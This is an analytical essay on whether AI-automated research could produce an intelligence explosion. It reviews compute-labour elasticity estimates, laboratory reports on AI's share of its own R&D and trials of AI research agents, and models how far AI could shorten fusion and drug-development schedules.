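*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways better AI can help research. The AI can do more work per chip, which raises s, or take over tasks that only people could do, which raises p. In the ten-day example, raising s from 100 to 1,000 lifts the speedup only from 4.8 to 5.0, while keeping s at 100 and raising p from 80% to 90% lifts it to 9.2. The paper deliberately leaves out the chips that experiments need, so it can't show whether those chips would be the next limit.

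### Labour and chips in one formula

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed of algorithmic progress as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of today's algorithms, K is the computing power available for research (usually called compute), and L is the research labour. F combines K and L using the constant-elasticity formula. The exponent φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for better ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain gets harder. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant.

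Once AI can replace a human researcher, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so a rise in A also raises L. Whether this loop explodes with K fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute |
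| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, computing power caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then explode only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In that case, even a fixed human staff could cause an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, they think an explosion is at least possible.

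Any ceiling on the speed of research may still be very high. The table shows how much faster research would go at today's level of algorithms if compute stayed fixed, assuming labour and compute each account for half of today's costs.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
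| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

The three ceilings in the bottom row depend a good deal on the equal split. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. With that share, the ceilings drop to 2.8, 7.6 and 58.

### Measuring the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a company should use more compute per employee, and the elasticity measures how much more.

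The calculation has two versions. The first counts all research compute equally. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, so the same chips can run fewer experiments as the models grow.

| Sample or method | Elasticity, all compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
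| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. This version therefore all but rules out an intelligence explosion, while the other allows one.

They disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute as its price fell, as they would if it were a good substitute for people. They also spent a growing share on these large experiments as the price rose, which is what buyers do when they can't replace an expensive input.

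Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first uses somewhat better data. But adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the result greatly, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the correct input.

The research compute data are the weakest part of the estimate. The two economists relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, nine times as much as to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would not affect the estimated elasticity, but missing a change in the ratio over time would. This is a particular problem for the second version, because a constant ratio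 implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

The paper calls the results of all these checks qualitatively similar, but the last row of the table deserves more attention. Its elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, so even the optimistic version has a ceiling in that check, though with equal cost shares the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's speed.

### Why the limit might bind late

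Epoch AI has argued that labour and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, and that a similar value in AI research would make a software explosion end early. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide. Manufacturing studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that raising every colleague to the level of the best would make progress six times faster.

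He also notes that economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments, supposedly a fixed input, then grows along with the labour. Researchers with plenty of time to think could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and try more ideas on small models. Given these options, Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

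He settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and says the difference hardly matters until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold is too high, because by the table above, research with 1,000 times the labour would already be only a third as fast at 0.83 as at 1. Even at 0.83, it would still be ten times faster than today, so his conclusion that the limit takes effect late mostly holds if his elasticity is right.

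Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion that multiplies effective training compute (chips and algorithms together) by 100,000 within a year, without new hardware. At recent growth rates, that much progress would take a little over four years. In a separate paper, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

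#### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

Sceptics reply that some ideas work on a small model but fail on a large one, so a company has to test them close to full size. Better algorithms don't let the company run more of these tests, because it uses the efficiency gains to train a more capable model, and the tests then have to be bigger too.

Davidson answers this too. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it didn't.

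But that progress came while training runs were growing, and may have depended on their growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. An extreme version of this pattern is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips.

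A more hopeful explanation for the pattern is that companies looked for algorithms suited to ever larger models because they expected ever more chips. With a fixed supply, they might look for different algorithms and find them. The historical data can't separate these explanations, because the companies' chip supply never stopped growing.

### What the laboratories report

Most measurements of AI's part in AI research come from the laboratories themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.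 None of the work had reached AL5.

The share of work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up the whole. By Amdahl's law, making 26% of a job 100 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole job only 1.35 times faster. Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, so the true gain is probably larger. But Anthropic's August risk report said its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later study at the company fits this reasonably well, since the part of the speedup it attributed to AI comes to a factor of about 1.8.

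OpenAI's "automated research intern" is meant for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days, though it still often needs human help. OpenAI reported that its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. All categories of research activity at OpenAI have increased since the start of the year, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. However, Ramez Naam reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Activity can rise while results stay flat if agents mostly do work that was not holding research back.

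The companies choose what to measure and what to publish. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a model had picked a better next research step than a human researcher 64% of the time. But Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had selected those 129 moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. The weakness of company data does not always favour the fast view, though. When Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR.

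Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of employees. That would help, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

### Two outside tests

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional credit for chips. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

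The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A rerun of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

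Both original runs ended with time left and less than half the AI budget spent, so these agents were held back by poor judgment about how to use their resources rather than by a lack of them. Poor judgment is a weak link too, but it is a shortage of good labour, which better models could fix. The test covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods.

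The other test has a clear score, the time taken to train a small language model. Volunteers compete to reduce it in the NanoGPT speedrun, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours of work on each further 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

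This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's results. On an internal test of speeding up training code, the speedup its models achieved rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The starting points may explain the difference, because volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements in the speedrun. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. If the comparison is right, AI research will progress in rapid bursts whenever new easy improvements become available, and those bursts will be poor evidence of how fast later progress will be.

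### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because improvements could get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

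They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5).

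The actual effect seems to be smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they judge that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

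At 9% per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop this strong would more than double the effect of each outside improvement, but it would not sustain progress without them.

The result depends heavily on the productivity gain and the yearly improvement in algorithms, both of which are uncertain. For the latter, the researchers use a threefold estimate from 2024 but also list a tenfold estimate from 2026. The table gives the strength of the loop for each combination of the two, with everything else unchanged.

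| Yearly improvement in algorithms | AI doubled productivity | AI quadrupled productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

In one of the four cases, the loop already sustains itself. The estimate for that case is probably too high, because it combines an inflated productivity figure with the assumption that research effort still only triples each year. Effort may well be growing faster than that, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

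The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If AI raised productivity only 1.2-fold over the first eight points and 3.3-fold over the last eight, the recent effect would be about 15% per point, which is roughly the threshold. Two of the paper's coauthors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

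### Observations that would decide the question

A laboratory could test the elasticity directly by giving randomly chosen teams extra compute or extra AI labour, but the increases would need to be large. With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.71 and 1 imply speedups of 2.4 and 3.2 times, which are hard to tell apart because research progress is so irregular. With 1,000 times the labour, they imply speedups of 4.9 and 32 times. The number of OpenAI's agents may be growing fast enough for a rough version of this test, but the company would also need to publish how fast its algorithms improved in the same months and how it divided its spending between staff, agents and experiments.

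Companies could also publish how often improvements found in small experiments hold up at full size. If tests at a thousandth of full size stay reliable as models grow, Davidson is probably right that computing power won't limit progress until late. The sceptics' case becomes much stronger if the test size needed for reliable results keeps rising with the models.

The effect of a more capable model is easier to measure. For a few months, a company could give half its researchers the new model, leave the other half with the old one, and compare their results. If completed research, not just code written, increased by 15% per index point, that would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

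Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers. If the original authors began to accept the agents' work, poor judgement would no longer be the obvious limit, and a shortage of experiments would be easier to detect.

If companies slow down for safety, some of this evidence could become misleading. OpenAI has already paused some training, and its chief scientist has said he hopes the industry will slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Unless laboratories record when and why they held back, a year of little progress could be mistaken for the effect of a compute shortage.

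## Whether AI can shorten work that depends on the physical world

AI researchers mostly wait for computers, but researchers in other fields also have to wait for steel to weaken, cells to divide or patients to recover, and faster thinking doesn't speed up any of those. Even if AI did all the thinking in a fusion project or a drug trial almost instantly, most of the schedule might remain, because most of it isn't spent thinking.

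In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He then lists five things that would still limit it.

| Limit | Example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | New laboratory methods replace some animal experiments |
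| Need for data | Particle physicists have too little data to choose between theories | AI speeds up the building of a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Better measuring tools help in biology, but AI could predict chaos only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
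| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors | They don't |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back a lot at first, and less as it finds ways around them. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thinks Amodei is too cautious and doubts anyone can be confident that a bottleneck can't be avoided when AI could put far more thought into it than our whole civilization has put into any topic. Amodei also expects AI to get around most of the limits eventually, so they disagree mainly about how long that would take.

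### Learned control of a fusion plasma

Fusion is a good test because researchers have already used AI on working machines. A tokamak shapes its plasma with magnetic coils, and a control system must adjust them thousands of times a second. Engineers usually build this system from separate controllers, and a new plasma shape requires a lot of redesign.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced those controllers with a single neural network. They trained it by trial and error in a simulator, then used it to run all 19 control coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak, without further tuning. In the basic test, the plasma's outline was typically 0.75 centimetres off target, against a goal of 2 centimetres. The team also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for a fifth of a second. They think existing methods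 could probably have done this too, but only with a great deal of engineering work, so the network mainly saved engineers' time.

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train controllers for DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States, each in less than a day. An early version let the plasma's edge drift towards the wall when the heating was stronger than in its training shot. After they changed the training, the edge was on average within 1.2 centimetres of its target in most tests. The method is spreading, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites 2026 papers on two more tokamaks, EAST and EXL-50U.

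A plasma with the right shape can still collapse. The leading cause is the tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break. Physicists call the collapse a disruption, and even a few disruptions could permanently damage parts of ITER. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D using a model that predicts the risk of tearing. The controller earned a reward of

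pressure, if the predicted risk is below k

k − risk, otherwise

where k is the highest risk the researchers would accept. The controller therefore learned to raise the pressure as far as it could without letting the risk reach k.

Under conventional control at high pressure, the plasma tore at 2.6 seconds and collapsed half a second later. With k set at 0.5 or 0.7, the AI-controlled plasmas lasted until the planned end. The most cautious setting, 0.2, failed because the controller had already reduced the heating to the lowest level the operators allowed and could not respond when an instability developed. A conventional shot at lower pressure also survived, so the AI's advantage was avoiding a collapse while giving up less performance. Seo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and a comparison of five shots can't show much more.

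Shutting a plasma down is risky too. When JET's operators raised the plasma current by about 15%, the share of shots that disrupted rose from about 20% to about 50%, and most of those disruptions came during shutdown. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, trained a model on past shutdowns and used it to plan safer ones. They planned a shutdown from a current 20% higher than in their earlier high-performance shots, and both attempts succeeded. However, the experiment took only nine shots, an old software fault took up two of them, and the researchers advise caution about the statistics. TCV's current of 170,000 amperes is also only about a twentieth of JET's.

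These are real gains in accuracy and reliability, but it's hard to estimate how many years they would save. Avoiding accidents may save the most time, because repairing a badly damaged reactor could take months or years.

### Designing and simulating SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes that AI will also speed up design and planning. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, expects a detailed computer model of the SPARC machine, called a "digital twin", to "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization", according to the American Nuclear Society's *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026).

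*How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* says AI could cut some simulations from months to milliseconds, and also that the AI versions run millions of times faster. These figures are inconsistent, because a month contains about 2.6 billion milliseconds, which makes the first speedup roughly a thousand times larger than the second. Even the smaller speedup would help physicists decide between shots what to try next. But engineers train the AI models on the slow simulations, so the models will tend to repeat any mistakes in the simulations' physics.

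So far, AI has not visibly brought SPARC's start date forward. In October 2025 SPARC's developer expected to turn the machine fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). It had already been working with Google DeepMind for four years. By September 2026 it gave the date only as 2027. Outside experts worried most about making the magnets. The company dates from 2018, according to Khaleej Times, and Shankland says it proved one kind of magnet with a large prototype in 2021 and another in 2024. Software can help design a coil, but engineers still have to wind, cool and test it.

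CFS's design work is also ahead of its experiments. Proctor (2026), in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, reported that the company had published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of its planned power plant, although SPARC had not yet run. If the plant's schedule depends mainly on SPARC's results, designing the plant faster won't bring it forward much. Fast design would be valuable if SPARC behaved unexpectedly and the company had to change its plans.

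### How much time a fusion project would save

AI hasn't shortened the neutron tests of wall materials. According to slides by Ibarra (2025), a demonstration plant would cause about 20 displacements per atom in its walls per year of full-power operation, while ITER will cause about one in its whole lifetime. Running ITER better therefore can't replace a dedicated neutron source.

*FAFNIR* (2014), a proposal for an interim neutron source, describes Europe's plan at the time to finish designing its demonstration plant by 2030, build it in ten years and start it in 2040. According to *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source for Fusion* (2014), the planners wanted test data at more than 10 displacements per atom before construction began. IFMIF-DONES is still being built and can't supply that data by 2030.

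The schedule below uses two of these planned durations, ten years for construction and 3.5 years for IFMIF-DONES to deliver its larger dose. The durations of the other steps are guesses. The schedule assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends.

| Step | Years without AI | Years if AI does design and control ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the neutron source | 4 | 4 |
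| Expose the wall samples | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complete the plant's design | 4 | 0.4 |
| Build the plant | 10 | 10 |
| Learn to control its plasma | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 24.5 | 18.2 |

A tenfold speedup in design and control shortens the project by 6.3 years, or about a quarter. Infinitely fast AI would cut only about eight more months. If engineers complete the design while they wait for the neutron tests, AI shortens the project from 20.5 years to 17.8, or by 13%.

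The result depends heavily on the guess for how long plasma control would take. If the new plant needed fourteen years for it, as JET did to reach its record Q, and AI cut that to 1.4, the whole project would fall from 35.5 years to 19.3. That surely overstates the saving, since JET's team spent part of the fourteen years modifying the machine. But AI could still save a lot of time if plasma control, rather than construction, turned out to be the slow part.

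AI might also shorten the neutron tests indirectly, by improving models of radiation damage. *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source for Fusion* projected that by the end of 2028 the proposed source could have given 42 displacements per atom to samples filling 25 cubic centimetres, but only 10.5 to samples filling 150. If better models let researchers rule out most materials in advance, the remaining samples could fit in the smaller volume and receive four times the dose in the same time. Researchers would first need some neutron data to check the models.

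### Drug development

Amodei is most optimistic about biology, where he guesses that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments. He thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

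He also argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after first noticing it. The example is weaker than it looks, because scientists saw the unusual DNA in the 1980s but didn't establish that bacteria use it against viruses until the 2000s, and establishing this took experiments as well as ideas.

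AI has already greatly improved one part of biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. Physics-based models had done much worse for decades before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize. But knowing a protein's shape helps mostly with the early stages of drug development. After that, a phase 1 trial checks a drug's safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. The durations below are illustrative round numbers, and real ones vary a lot between diseases.

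| Step | Years without AI | Years if AI designs drugs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target and design a drug | 3 | 0.3 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Regulators' review | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13.5 | 10.8 |

Here AI saves 20% of the time, but the trials and the review still take 8.5 years, so researchers could complete only one round in a decade. Amodei's forecast requires several rounds because he expects a drug to need "a few tries", and he assumes each could take about a year from start to finish.

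He gets this figure from the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. He argues that most trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to distinguish a small benefit from chance. For a given level of certainty, the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many. AI could therefore shorten trials by designing much better drugs, without lowering the standard of proof.

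But COVID was an unusually favourable case, because so many people were catching it that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. A drug that prevents a slow disease may work just as well, but its effect could take years to appear. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes scientists will find early signs in the body that reliably predict the long-term result. But to trust those signs, they would first have to compare them with long-term results in at least some people.

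### Power and chips for AI itself

AI developers also depend on factories, power lines and construction crews. Suppose a company plans to expand its computing capacity 3.3-fold a year, the estimated worldwide rate, but the grid connection for its new data centres is six months late. Until the power arrives, the company will have about 55% of the computing capacity it planned, or 30% if the connection is a year late. A shortage of memory chips would have much the same effect, because processors can't run without memory.

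Delays like these are less serious than fusion's, because a company with half its planned chips can still train models and sell access to them. A one-year delay in the power supply should therefore push a forecast back by at most a year, unless every later expansion is late too.

Mumgaard told Axios that AI can help with the supply of energy as well as the demand. Even if he is right, his company's first power plant is due years after the dates in the fastest AI forecasts, so developers would have to power the systems in those forecasts some other way.

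### Parallel trials, automated laboratories and robots

The drug schedule follows a single drug, but AI could design many and companies could test them at the same time. Suppose each drug that enters trials has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. Testing ten at once gives a 65% chance that at least one will work, and testing thirty gives a 96% chance. If AI chose candidates well enough to double each one's chance, testing ten would give an 89% chance. Each trial would take as long as before, but patients would probably not have to wait through a series of failures. Companies would need to find enough patients and money for all the trials, and the odds would be worse if the drugs were based on the same mistaken theory of the disease.

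Amodei wants AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants. A robot that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job. It can also handle many experiments at once, but it can't make each one finish much sooner. If cells need five days to grow and a technician needs one day to handle them, a robot that did the handling instantly would only shorten the cycle from six days to five.

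The benefit of automation therefore depends on how many rounds the research needs. A large enough laboratory can test a thousand molecules in one round if scientists already know which ones they want to test, but they have to wait for every round if each result determines what to try next. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. But he is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some will fail. His tenfold speedup is still a proposal. He bases it on arguments about past discoveries, and no laboratory has measured such a speedup across a whole field.

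Robots could do more for fusion, where construction takes up most of the schedule. If they halved the time to build both the neutron source and the plant, the AI-assisted project would take 11.2 years instead of 18.2. That would save slightly more time than making design and control ten times faster. If robots could also build more robots, the workforce might grow quickly. A workforce that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

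That growth can't start until robots can do most of the work in a robot factory, including fiddly assembly, for which their hands aren't yet good enough. Amodei suggests only that AI could "in theory" design robots for its own use. Even with excellent construction robots, the wall samples would spend 3.5 years of the 11.2-year schedule in the neutron beam, unless someone first built a stronger neutron source.
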